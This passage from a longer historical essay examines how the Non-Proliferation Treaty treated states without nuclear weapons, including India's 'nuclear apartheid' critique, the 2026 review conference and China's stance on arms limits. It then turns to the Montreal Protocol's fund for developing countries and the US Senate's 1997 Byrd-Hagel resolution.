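The August draft mentioned disarmament only in its preamble, as an intention. Canada, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Poland supported the draft without reservations, according to the United Nations, and Burns doubted that an obligation to negotiate was better than a declaration of intention. Several other members, not all of them non-aligned, wanted something stronger. Romania, a member of the Soviet bloc, said that without further measures the treaty would "legalize the division of the world into nuclear and non-nuclear States". It wanted the nuclear powers to accept precise legal obligations to stop making nuclear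 weapons, cut their stocks and finally destroy them.

Trivedi distrusted preambles because of the 1963 test ban treaty. Its parties had promised in the preamble to keep negotiating an end to all tests, but four years later he thought the world had moved further from that goal.

Castañeda agreed about the preamble but not about the remedy. He accepted that the nuclear powers could not promise to conclude disarmament agreements with each other, but thought they could promise to try. His draft article would have obliged each of them to negotiate in good faith, "with all speed and perseverance", on ending tests, stopping manufacture and eliminating stockpiles. He said that demanding specific measures at once would amount to opposing any treaty.

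This is the main reason Article VI has no timetable. A deadline for disarmament would have required Washington and Moscow to guarantee the result of talks in which either could refuse the other's terms. Both were also unwilling to delay the treaty until they had settled their verification disputes. This argument explains why neither superpower could promise a joint agreement by, say, 1975, but not why they could not have negotiated a production halt first and then written it into the treaty. Trivedi noticed that the other delegates applied realism selectively. He said that if it was unrealistic to expect the nuclear powers to accept limits, it was just as unrealistic to expect enthusiasm from the states the treaty would leave exposed.

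Even he did not insist on dates. He thought an ideal treaty would contain a disarmament programme, but the nuclear powers would not consider one. He instead suggested an article, linked to the treaty's review conferences, in which they would affirm their solemn resolve to disarm.

The final article requires the parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general disarmament. Mexico had gained a legal obligation. It had also separated nuclear measures from general disarmament, which the preamble had made look like a precondition for nuclear measures. But the article dropped Mexico's list of specific measures and placed the duty on "each of the Parties" rather than on the nuclear powers, so states without nuclear weapons, such as Burundi, are also legally required to pursue disarmament talks.

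Article VIII comes closest to setting a deadline, providing for a conference after five years to review how the treaty is working. Mulley pressed for the review to cover the aims in the preamble as well, including an early end to the arms race. He thought the treaty would not last without some progress on disarmament. This was a fair warning, but states without nuclear weapons could enforce it only by leaving the treaty.

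### Who counts as a nuclear power, and for how long

Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* lists the five states that qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. China had exploded its first device 26 months before the cutoff. The date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no other state could qualify by testing a device.

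A state that tested later could not join on the same terms, however strong it became, unless the parties amended the treaty. The clause had an obvious practical purpose, since an open category would have rewarded the tests that the treaty was meant to prevent. But it also created a permanent distinction between the five governments that had built their bombs first and all the others, based only on timing.

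States without nuclear weapons got part of what they wanted in the rules for the treaty's entry into force. Mexico had asked for about sixty ratifications, nearly all of which would have come from such states. The final text required forty, in addition to those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain.

They gained more on the treaty's duration. The August draft would have lasted indefinitely, which Britain preferred. Italy proposed a fixed term, renewed automatically for each party that did not give notice. Article X combines the two ideas by having a conference decide, after 25 years, whether the treaty continues indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The parties make this decision by majority, so a state cannot let its own membership lapse, as Italy's plan would have allowed. It can still withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme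 interests" of the country.

In Fearon's model, high stakes lead states to hold out for better terms. Scheduling a decision after 25 years on how long to extend the treaty lowered those stakes somewhat. It also gave states without nuclear weapons a date on which the nuclear powers would need their votes.

### Why most states signed

The treaty came into force in March 1970, and over the following decades nearly every state joined it. Many gave up little by joining. Austria had already renounced nuclear weapons in the 1955 treaty that restored its independence, and most countries could not have built a bomb.

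Nuclear weapons were expensive for the states that could build them. Mulley cited a UN expert report that estimated the cost of a modest nuclear force at $1.7 billion or more over ten years, and of a small but high-quality one at $5.6 billion. A government might decide not to build bombs because of the expense, but it needed to get something from the treaty itself before it had a reason to sign away the option.

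One benefit of joining was access to reactors. The Stimson Center (2018) describes Articles II and IV as a "grand bargain", in which states gave up weapons in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology. It also stresses how hard American officials had to work to persuade or coerce governments into joining. A signature is therefore not good evidence that a government thought the terms fair.

The superpowers already protected their allies. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs, but they had American guarantees, and West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 and Japan in 1970. The non-aligned states had no such guarantees. Egypt and Romania asked for them in the treaty's text and were refused, although a Security Council resolution in June 1968 promised some help against nuclear attack. Trivedi objected that guarantees "are not the same thing as security".

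The most general reason was that a state's neighbours would be bound as well. Most governments were never going to compete with the United States, and were more worried about the country next door. The payoffs in a simple example show how an unfair treaty can still help them. Suppose that each of two neighbours can build a bomb at a cost of 3. A state that alone has the bomb gains 5 before paying for it, while its neighbour loses 8. If both have it, each loses 2 and also pays the cost. The outcomes for one of them are then:

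| | Neighbour does not build | Neighbour builds |
|---|---|---|
| It does not build | 0 | −8 |
| It builds | 2 | −5 |

Each state does better by building nuclear weapons, whatever its neighbour does, so without a treaty both build and end at −5. A treaty that binds both leaves each at 0. If each also resents its second-class status and counts that as a loss of 2, it ends at −2, which is still three points better than the race. But a state that signs while its neighbour builds ends at −10, twice the loss it would take if it built too.

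The numbers are invented, but Latin American governments acted on similar reasoning. They had negotiated a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, and Mexico's Senate approved it in September 1967. The Non-Proliferation Treaty extended that kind of mutual restraint to regions where neighbours had not managed to arrange it themselves.

### India, Brazil and China

China, the rival India feared most, had tested a thermonuclear bomb in June 1967. Trivedi said that India could also make nuclear weapons but had chosen not to, and that the Chinese test had not changed its policy. In September he told the committee that China was completely opposed to signing any non-proliferation treaty, so it would not be bound even by the ban on passing weapons to other states, which he called vital for a country like India. By signing, India would have given up its own option to build nuclear weapons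 without gaining any restraint on China. It refused to sign, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device that it described as peaceful.

Firstpost's *Nuclear Security Summit* credits Trivedi with the phrase "nuclear apartheid" for the division that the treaty created. In his speeches, he separated his grievance about weapons from his grievance about peaceful technology. He wanted the same restraint on weapons for every country. He opposed any restraint on peaceful research but would accept international regulation of peaceful technology if it applied to everyone. He said India supported the non-proliferation of weapons and, equally, the proliferation of peaceful technology.

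Brazil made the same distinction and was more open that research was its main concern. Trivedi (1967), in *Telegram from Ambassador Trivedi, 'Non-Aligned Meeting'*, reported a private discussion that June in which the Brazilian delegate, Azeredo da Silveira, said that non-nuclear states could agree to a monopoly of weapons but not to one of research, which would leave them at the mercy of the nuclear powers. Brazil wanted the right to make its own nuclear explosives for peaceful use, and help with reactors could not meet that demand. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, Brazil called the revised text an encouraging improvement in 1968 but asked for further changes. It stayed out of the treaty for thirty years.

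China had less reason than either to join quickly. Under Article IX(3), its 1964 test made it a nuclear-weapon state whether or not it signed. Until it joined, it had no obligations under Article I or VI, while most of its potential rivals were promising not to acquire nuclear weapons. It joined in 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state.

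## The discrimination critique after 1970

India was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it carried out its "peaceful" nuclear test in the Rajasthan desert in May 1974. *A Nonproliferation Disaster* (Dhanapala and Kimball, 2008) reports that the plutonium came from a reactor that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful use.

The countries that exported nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus what its members may sell and on what conditions. This was supply denial, and India had no vote on it. The group's rules also affected developing countries that had signed the treaty and complied with it. Article IV had promised them cooperation on civilian nuclear energy, but the exporters now set the conditions.

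Tannenwald describes a later version of this dispute. Plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so arms controllers would like fewer countries to have them. At least eighteen countries already enrich uranium. The United Arab Emirates permanently gave up the option in a nuclear agreement with the United States, and supporters of non-proliferation began to recommend that agreement as a model. South Korean leaders thought it unfair that Washington let Japan, but not South Korea, enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. The safety reason for the restriction is real, but the restriction works much like a second cut-off date because countries that built their plants early keep them.

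### A permanent treaty and a test ban

In 1995 the treaty's members had to decide how long it would last, as Article X required. The United States campaigned worldwide for a permanent extension without conditions. *Nearing a Fork in the Road* (Graham and Shaw, 1998) recounts the campaign, which Thomas Graham led. That May the members agreed without a vote to extend the treaty indefinitely.

In return for the extension, the states without nuclear weapons got a statement of principles on disarmament, a more demanding review process, and a resolution calling on every state in the Middle East to join the treaty. Arab governments, which wanted Israel to give up its undeclared weapons, would have insisted on a vote on the extension if the conference had not adopted the resolution. Tannenwald notes that the statement of principles named the elimination of nuclear weapons as the treaty's goal for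 the first time, whereas Article VI had required only negotiations in good faith. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided, said that the extension did not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their monopoly forever.

But none of these concessions included a timetable for disarmament, and the members could not revoke the extension if the nuclear powers ignored the concessions. If the members had extended the treaty for another 25 years instead, the nuclear powers would have needed their votes again in 2020.

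The following year India refused to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, although it had been the first country to call for an end to testing, in 1954. It complained that the ban came after the nuclear powers had conducted over 2,000 tests and had no connection to disarmament. The treaty forbids explosions but not laboratory experiments or computer simulations, which are far more useful to a state with data from hundreds of tests than to one with data from a single test. China had made much the same complaint about the partial ban of 1963, but by 1996 it had just finished its own series of tests and supported the new ban. According to Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, China insisted on a clause that keeps the ban from taking effect until 44 named countries, including India, have joined. Singh called the clause coercive. In practice it gave India a veto, and the ban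 is still not in force.

### Singh's case for the tests of 1998

India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own at the end of the month. That autumn, Singh (1998) defended the Indian tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, published in the American journal Foreign Affairs.

Singh starts from the principle that every state's security interests are equally legitimate, and argues that the nuclear order violates it. Four nuclear powers protect a band of countries "from Vancouver to Vladivostok". American weapons also cover Latin America, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and China has its own weapons. That leaves Africa and southern Asia without protection. India has two nuclear neighbours, China and Pakistan. China attacked India in 1962 and has since helped Pakistan build its bomb. Singh considers that help a flagrant violation of the Non-Proliferation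 Treaty.

In 1995 the nuclear powers obtained a permanent treaty while modernising the arsenals they had promised to negotiate away. Singh concludes that this permanently legitimised their weapons, and that India could have lived with an unused nuclear option only in a world that had not formally accepted nuclear weapons.

Singh then asks why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they make the five recognised powers safer, and why the five keep them if deterrence does not work. India would accept either universal disarmament or equal security for everyone, but not "two standards for national security".

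This argument is hard to answer for any official who maintains that the bomb is vital to one country and useless to the next. However, it leaves out a third possibility, that nuclear weapons may make each owner safer and everybody else less safe, because every additional arsenal adds to the risk of theft, accident or miscalculation. In that case a sixth nuclear power could be right about its own security and the world would still be better off with five, or with none. The argument also justifies Pakistan's bomb as well as India's, which Singh more or less accepted, and it would justify one for any other state that lacks a protector.

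South Africa is a difficult case for Singh's argument because it belongs to one of the two regions left without protection, yet it dismantled its small arsenal, joined the treaty, and in 1995 persuaded many other African states to support the permanent extension. India and South Africa faced the same unequal treaty, but South Africa had no neighbour like China, so their different choices seem to have more to do with their neighbours than with the treaty.

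### Did discrimination drive India's decisions?

Some American conservatives dismiss complaints about the treaty's unfairness as "a cynical rationalization" for building weapons. Tannenwald replies that states with no interest in the bomb make the same complaints. That is good evidence that Egypt or Brazil means what it says. But it doesn't show that unfairness caused India to build weapons, since a government can hold a sincere grievance and act for other reasons.

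Singh's own chronology suggests other reasons. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri began looking into an underground nuclear explosion with the Chinese war in mind. He died in January 1966, two and a half years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, so the project began before the discrimination that was later used to justify it. That discrimination also hardly changed during the treaty's first 25 years in force, so it cannot by itself explain why India tested in 1974, stopped for 24 years, and then tested five devices in three days.

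The events of 1995 and 1996 are better evidence for Singh because they did change something. India prepared a test in late 1995, a few months after the permanent extension, and called it off under American pressure. It could see a test ban coming, after which any test would do it much more diplomatic damage. But a perfectly equal ban would have put India under the same time pressure. India seems to have been concerned about soon losing the option to test, which is a complaint about the gap rather than about unequal rules. Negotiating a limit can therefore hurry a trailing state into doing what the limit is supposed to prevent.

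In a letter to President Clinton that the New York Times printed, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee gave China and Pakistan as the reasons for India's 1998 nuclear tests.

Domestic politics is another explanation. Graham and Shaw think that India conducted both the 1974 and the 1998 tests mainly for domestic reasons, although they accept that resentment of the double standard contributed to the second decision. At the time of the 1998 tests, Vajpayee's party had been in office for only two months, and its manifesto had promised to reconsider India's nuclear policy. Singh denies that votes were the motive, arguing that one simple, low-yield device would have been enough to please the public, whereas India tested a range of designs. That range shows that the scientists wanted a working arsenal, but it is weak evidence of why politicians gave permission that May. Graham and Shaw published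 their article in *The Nonproliferation Review*, whose readers included American officials, and a domestic explanation suited those who did not want to blame the treaty they had just made permanent.

*The search for a scientific temper* (2010) argues for a less familiar explanation, that India's anticolonial tradition valued Western science but distrusted its destructive side and hoped for a more ethical modernity. On this account, India's long gap between nuclear tests, its campaigning for disarmament and its refusal to sign treaties were all part of one project. This explains India's ambivalence well but is less useful for explaining particular dates.

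On balance, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal terms gave India a good reason not to join, and staying out kept its option to build nuclear weapons legally open. But China, Pakistan and Indian elections better explain India's decisions to exercise that option.

The political scientist Shampa Biswas criticised the phrase in *"Nuclear Apartheid" as Political Position* (2001). It described a real inequality, but it also served India's own claim to status. Opponents of apartheid in South Africa wanted to abolish the ranking of people by race, whereas India's government denounced the ranking of states and then claimed the higher rank. Vajpayee announced that India was "a nuclear weapon state", the treaty's term for the five, and Singh's essay has a section headed "Join the Club".

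Some Indian commentators were frank about the change. Graham and Shaw quote Jasjit Singh, who directed a defence institute in New Delhi, as saying that India could now be "somewhat more relaxed about the need for universal disarmament". The editor C. Raja Mohan said India had dropped "all that baggage". Jaswant Singh's essay, however, repeats India's call for a treaty to eliminate nuclear weapons within a specified time.

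### An exception for India and a ban for everyone

Two later events made it clearer which remedy India preferred. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh, of the rival Congress party, announced plans for trade in civilian nuclear technology. India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to international inspectors. It would keep its weapons and could make more. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which existed mainly because of India's first test, exempted India from its rules.

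Dhanapala and Kimball had urged the group to refuse. They pointed out that India had not signed the test ban, unlike 178 other countries, and was still producing fissile material for weapons. The exception would give India trading rights that the rules had reserved for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Imported fuel could also free India's limited uranium supply for bombs. They thought the deal would distinguish between good and bad proliferators.

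Defenders of the US-India nuclear deal could reasonably argue that it put more of the world's nuclear plants under inspection, which is why Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported it. Indian leaders, according to Tannenwald, thought it corrected a long-standing injustice. But it did so only for India. States such as Egypt had renounced nuclear weapons by ratifying the treaty, in Egypt's case in 1981, while India had refused to join, built them, and now had much the same access to reactors. The treaty's cut-off date was less rigid in practice than in its text, at least for a large state that Washington wanted as a partner.

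Pakistan asked for the same exception and did not get it. It then blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, saying that the exception would widen the gap between the Indian and Pakistani stockpiles. India had demanded such a halt from the nuclear powers in 1967. Pakistan now feared that a halt would freeze its position behind India.

In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the United Nations. It forbids every member to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and has no cut-off date or privileged class of states. States without the weapons largely wrote it, so it also met their complaint about being excluded from writing the rules. On paper, this was the non-discriminatory disarmament that India had asked for since the 1960s.

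India abstained on the resolution that started the negotiations and did not attend them. It said it preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any nuclear-armed state can block a decision. India could reasonably argue that the ban would not bind China or Pakistan unless they joined, so signing would mean disarming alone. No nuclear-armed state has joined. But one might have expected a government concerned mainly with unequal rules to help write equal ones. India's acceptance of an exception in 2008 and its absence from the 2017 negotiations both fit Biswas's criticism fairly well.

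### The record on disarmament and the spread of weapons

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, according to the usual historical estimates. In 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent, the total was somewhat under 40,000, roughly the same as when the treaty opened for signature in 1968. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates the total in January 2026 at 12,187.

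| Year | Warheads worldwide | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | about 70,000 | 100% |
| 1995 | somewhat under 40,000 | over half |
| 2026 | 12,187 | 17% |

Trivedi could therefore have said in 1995 that a quarter of a century of Article VI had produced no net disarmament. Since then the total number of warheads has fallen by more than two thirds. It is unclear how much Article VI contributed, because the end of the Cold War gave Washington and Moscow their own reasons to cut. The fall has nearly ended. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, explain that the total still declines only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745.

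The cuts did little to reduce the inequality India complained of. A state with no bombs is in much the same position whether its nuclear rival has 30,000 or 5,000. To close that gap, the nuclear powers would have to reach zero, or at least make it credible that they will, and their conduct has given little reason to believe it. In 2000 they agreed to thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, but at the 2005 review conference the United States and others would not acknowledge the commitment. When the Obama administration ratified the New START treaty with Russia, it also committed to an expensive modernisation of the American arsenal.

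The treaty has done much better at preventing the spread of weapons. Graham and Shaw recall forecasts from the early 1960s of 20 to 30 nuclear-armed states by the end of the 1970s. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, credits the treaty and its related institutions with preventing a world of 30 or 40. Today there are nine: the five recognised powers; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty; and North Korea, which joined but announced in 2003 that it was leaving. The forecasts may have been too high even without a treaty, since bombs are expensive and American allies had another source of protection. But the treaty probably deserves part of the credit.

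Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty say that its success benefits states without nuclear weapons most. *A Broken Bargain?*, by the British research group BASIC, describes a logic of collective security among these states, similar to the restraint between neighbours that gave many of them a reason to sign. Tannenwald, although critical of the treaty, agrees that most governments still see it as serving their interests. It has 191 members, and very few have tried to leave.

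South Asia is a useful test of this defence because its two main rivals, India and Pakistan, stayed outside the treaty. After India's 1974 test, the American ambassador, Patrick Moynihan, told Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that India had made a huge mistake. He argued that India was already the strongest power in the region, and that a nuclear-armed Pakistan would one day be able to threaten it over Kashmir, the territory both countries claim. Pakistan had started its bomb programme in 1972, so India's test did not cause it, but Moynihan was right about India's relative position. India's advantage in soldiers, tanks and money counts for less now that both countries have the bomb, and they fought again in May 2025. A treaty that bound both countries would have preserved that advantage, but it would also have left China armed.

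The defence is weakest for a state like India, because the treaty leaves its most dangerous neighbour armed. Egypt has a similar problem with Israel. Tannenwald also finds that the resentment has led members that do not want nuclear weapons to refuse stricter inspections and tighter rules on withdrawal, because they think the new duties would again fall mainly on them. After 1995 they could no longer bargain with a vote on the treaty's future, but they could still withhold this kind of cooperation.

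### The failed review conference of 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year, until it expired in February 2026. The Dominican Republic Post's *Why is China resisting a nuclear treaty with the US and Russia?* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, says President Trump rejected a Russian offer to prolong the treaty because he wanted a new agreement that included China. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* points out that the expiry left the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

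The treaty's members met in New York that spring for their five-yearly review and ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on nuclear plants under international inspection. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, reported that the conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the text forward because he saw there was no consensus.

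Even an agreement would have served the states without nuclear weapons poorly. The five nuclear powers disagreed about Iran, Ukraine and each other's arsenals, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that they had calls for them to begin negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently, removed. The final version referred to a "constructive dialogue" that could facilitate arms control talks later. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the drafters also dropped or weakened criticism of growing arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, and the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession.

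Dhanapala had offered members almost exactly that last assurance in 1995. Its disappearance is the best recent evidence for Singh's claim that the permanent extension legitimised the five arsenals for good. But the draft was never adopted and has no legal force, and Article VI still binds the five. The other members also kept a call for nuclear powers to ratify the test ban in the draft after the United States tried to remove it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that if they neglected their obligations under the treaty, they should not assume others would keep theirs. The next review is in 2031.

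### China and three-way limits

China is on both sides of this dispute. It is one of the five privileged nuclear-weapon states and helped weaken the disarmament text in New York. But it also refuses to join the United States and Russia in accepting limits, citing its much smaller arsenal.

On 16 October 2026 China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that China's nuclear forces were not remotely on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia. She called asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026). She said that the United States, with its huge arsenal, had a special responsibility to disarm first. Six months earlier, China's disarmament director, Sun Xiaobo, had told the review conference that American proposals for multilateral talks were an attempt to shift that responsibility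 onto others.

The numbers support Mao's description. Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026), an Azerbaijani news report, cites SIPRI's January estimates of about 620 warheads for China, 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia. China has about an eighth as many as the United States. A freeze at these levels would preserve a large gap that China is able to narrow.

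The United States replies that China is using the time to build. Trump said in November that China was "going hot and heavy" on nuclear weapons. His under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, argued that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer made sense when the United States faced threats from several. At the review conference, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw added that Article VI applies to all five recognised powers, including China. Yeaw is correct, because the article has no exemption for the smallest arsenals.

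China is adding launchers for intercontinental missiles faster than it is adding warheads. It has more of these launchers than either the United States or Russia, and has loaded missiles into three large new silo fields. SIPRI's estimate of its warheads rose from about 600 to 620 during 2025. Forecasts often mention a level of 1,000. To reach that by January 2030, China would need to add 95 a year, nearly five times as many as in 2025. Even then it would have only about a quarter of either rival's usable stockpile. The silos give Washington a reason to expect faster growth, since a state that builds hundreds of them probably intends to fill many. But China would need many years to reach parity in warheads, and it may not want parity.

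China's objection would be weaker against a common ceiling than against a freeze. If the United States, Russia and China all accepted New START's limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, China could expand for a long time before reaching it, since Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may have deployed up to 34. China might still refuse because of the inspections, which are riskier for a small arsenal that relies partly on concealment. The United States might also be unwilling to offer equal ceilings, because Russia and China together could deploy 3,100 warheads against its 1,550. Although the two are not formal allies, American planners worry about having to deter both at once. If Washington asked for a higher limit, it would be proposing a ratio, much like the one Kato Kanji rejected in 1921.

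The American reply is more persuasive about the phrase "at this stage". China's traditional position is that it will join after the United States and Russia have made deep cuts. Without a figure for those cuts, China can keep building for as long as its rivals have more weapons, and each side can cite the other's arsenal as a reason to wait.

There were small signs of movement in November 2026. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on the 19th and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but not on limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi Jinping's statement called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts first. Trump said that morning that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States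 gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called hard for him to do. If his account is accurate, China would accept a freeze on its arsenal in return for American cuts. On SIPRI's totals, the exchange would leave the United States with about five warheads for each Chinese one, instead of eight.

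## Money and extra time for late developers, 1972 to 2015

The Non-Proliferation Treaty had made a vague promise of help with nuclear energy. In later environmental talks, poorer countries tried to secure money, technology and extra time before they accepted any limit. They got most of what they wanted in the talks on the ozone layer.

Developing countries were suspicious of environmental limits before the ozone problem emerged. Many were reluctant even to attend the United Nations' first large conference on the environment, held in Stockholm in 1972. Rajan (1994), in *India and the North-South Politics of Global Environmental Issues*, writes that they saw environmental protection as a way for industrialised countries to obstruct their development. This is the same objection that trailing states make to a weapons freeze, applied to factories and power stations.

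### Why China and India stayed out of the ozone treaty

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These gases destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by about the end of the century.

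Under the original rule, described on the United Nations Environment Programme's page *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms a head could start to comply ten years later than other countries. In the meantime it could increase its use up to 0.3 kilograms a head. It would then measure its cuts from its average use in 1995 to 1997, or from 0.3 kilograms a head if that was lower.

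The ceiling was generous. India made about 7,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1989 and, with some 850 million people, could have used roughly 250,000 tonnes a year. India and China still refused to join.

China and India thought that the countries that had caused the problem should pay for it. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reports that industrialised countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88 percent of the CFCs. China and India had also invested in the industry, and by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. A Chinese environmental official said that China would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but that "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that it would go on making the chemicals.

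India worried most about access to technology. The companies developing substitutes were in industrialised countries and were often the same ones that had sold the CFCs. Having to buy from them would make India dependent on foreign suppliers who profited from the ban. The treaty promised only to "facilitate" access to substitutes, wording that India's environment minister, Z. A. Ansari, called "delightfully vague".

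Some of the rules were also plainly unequal. Rajan points out that the treaty banned developing countries, but not industrialised ones, from exporting CFCs to non-members. Only industrialised countries could withdraw from the treaty. Changes to the timetable needed support from countries accounting for at least half of members' consumption, which gave the industrialised countries a veto.

China and India could hold out because the treaty would fail without them. Pfluger cites projections that growing use in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four kept to Article 5. By May 1990 only 26 of about 130 eligible developing countries had joined.

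### The London fund

India's environment ministry put the cost of switching to substitutes at $2 billion, though a later study estimated $1.2 billion. Most industrialised countries accepted that they would have to pay, but in May 1990 the American government opposed a separate fund with new money. Some of its officials apparently feared that poor countries would demand the same over global warming. The government gave way a few weeks later, under pressure from its allies, from politicians of both parties and from companies that made CFCs.

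The members met in London that June. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) contains the terms they agreed:

1. Industrialised countries would pay the agreed incremental costs of developing countries, meaning the extra cost of replacing CFCs, on top of existing aid.
2. A Multilateral Fund would start with $160 million for 1991 to 1993. It could grow by $80 million as more countries joined, and Rajan says that the members had India and China particularly in mind.
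3. Seven developing and seven industrialised countries would run the fund. If they could not reach consensus, a decision would need a majority of each group.
4. A developing country that received too little money or technology to comply could report this to the other members, who could not start non-compliance proceedings against it while they considered the case.

The members also removed the three unequal rules. Technology was harder to settle because private companies owned the patents. Chris Patten, the British minister who chaired the meeting, told Parliament that governments could not guarantee the transfer of technology they did not own (Hansard, 1990). The members instead promised to "take every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes on fair terms.

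The fourth term let developing countries remain members and ask for relief from their obligations if the rich countries did not pay. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had not given states without nuclear weapons this option.

India's delegate in London said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. China announced a year later that it would join, and the members raised the fund to $200 million (Hansard, 1991). India ratified in June 1992.

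Pfluger concludes that the payments were the main reason China and India joined, and that the threat of trade sanctions was secondary. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, and they also planned to ban some products containing CFCs. Trade restrictions were already in the 1987 text and had not brought either country in, but this supports Pfluger's view only weakly, because most of the restrictions had not yet started to hurt. Even at $240 million for all developing countries, the first budget was a fifth of the lower estimate for India alone. The promise to keep paying as costs arose was probably worth more than that initial sum.

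### What the delay and the fund achieved

The money came slowly. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* (1995) complained that India had received just over $10 million. But the Multilateral Fund had a budget of $510 million for 1994 to 1996, and it later agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close down CFC production, according to India Environment Portal's *To fix the hole*. By 2021 it had provided $3.73 billion to 148 developing countries. Environmental Investigation Agency's *Saving the Planet by Degrees* (2021) credits this support with ending the consumption of more than 283,000 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by how much each damages ozone.

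Every country has now joined the treaty. Patten told Parliament that under the 1987 terms, chlorine in the atmosphere would have risen from 3.5 parts per billion to about 5.9 by 2040. Under the London terms, he expected it to peak in 1997, slightly above the 1990 level, and fall to about 3 by 2040. The world could therefore let poor countries start late, provided they joined and the rich ones moved faster.

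The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992, according to a World Meteorological Organization bulletin reported by China's state news agency, Xinhua. But Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that emissions from ozone-depleting chemicals used as industrial raw materials, along with space debris, could delay full recovery by up to a decade.

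### The climate treaties and the Senate's refusal

India hoped that the London terms would become a model for other environmental treaties. The United States insisted that they set no precedent.

Giving late developers money and extra time follows from the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". It holds that every state has a duty to protect the environment, but rich states should do more, and sooner, because they caused more of the damage and can better afford to repair it. An early version appears in the Stockholm declaration of 1972, which warned that standards suited to the most advanced countries could impose an "unwarranted social cost" on developing ones. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 adopted the phrase itself and called on developed countries to take the lead.

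The convention listed the industrialised and former communist countries in an annex and treated the other 129 as developing. In Berlin in 1995, its members decided that the next agreement would place new obligations only on the countries in the annex. They planned to finish that agreement in Kyoto in December 1997.

On 25 July 1997, before the Kyoto climate conference, the United States Senate passed a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The vote was 95 to 0, according to a later resolution of the Wisconsin Legislature. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) opposes any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would set new limits on rich countries' emissions unless developing countries accept "new specific scheduled commitments" within the same period. The resolution was not binding,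 but ratifying a treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

The senators made the leading state's version of the objection, arguing that unequal treatment could cost Americans jobs and put their companies at a disadvantage in trade. They also called the exemption environmentally flawed, because developing countries' emissions might pass those of the United States and other industrialised countries as early as 2015.

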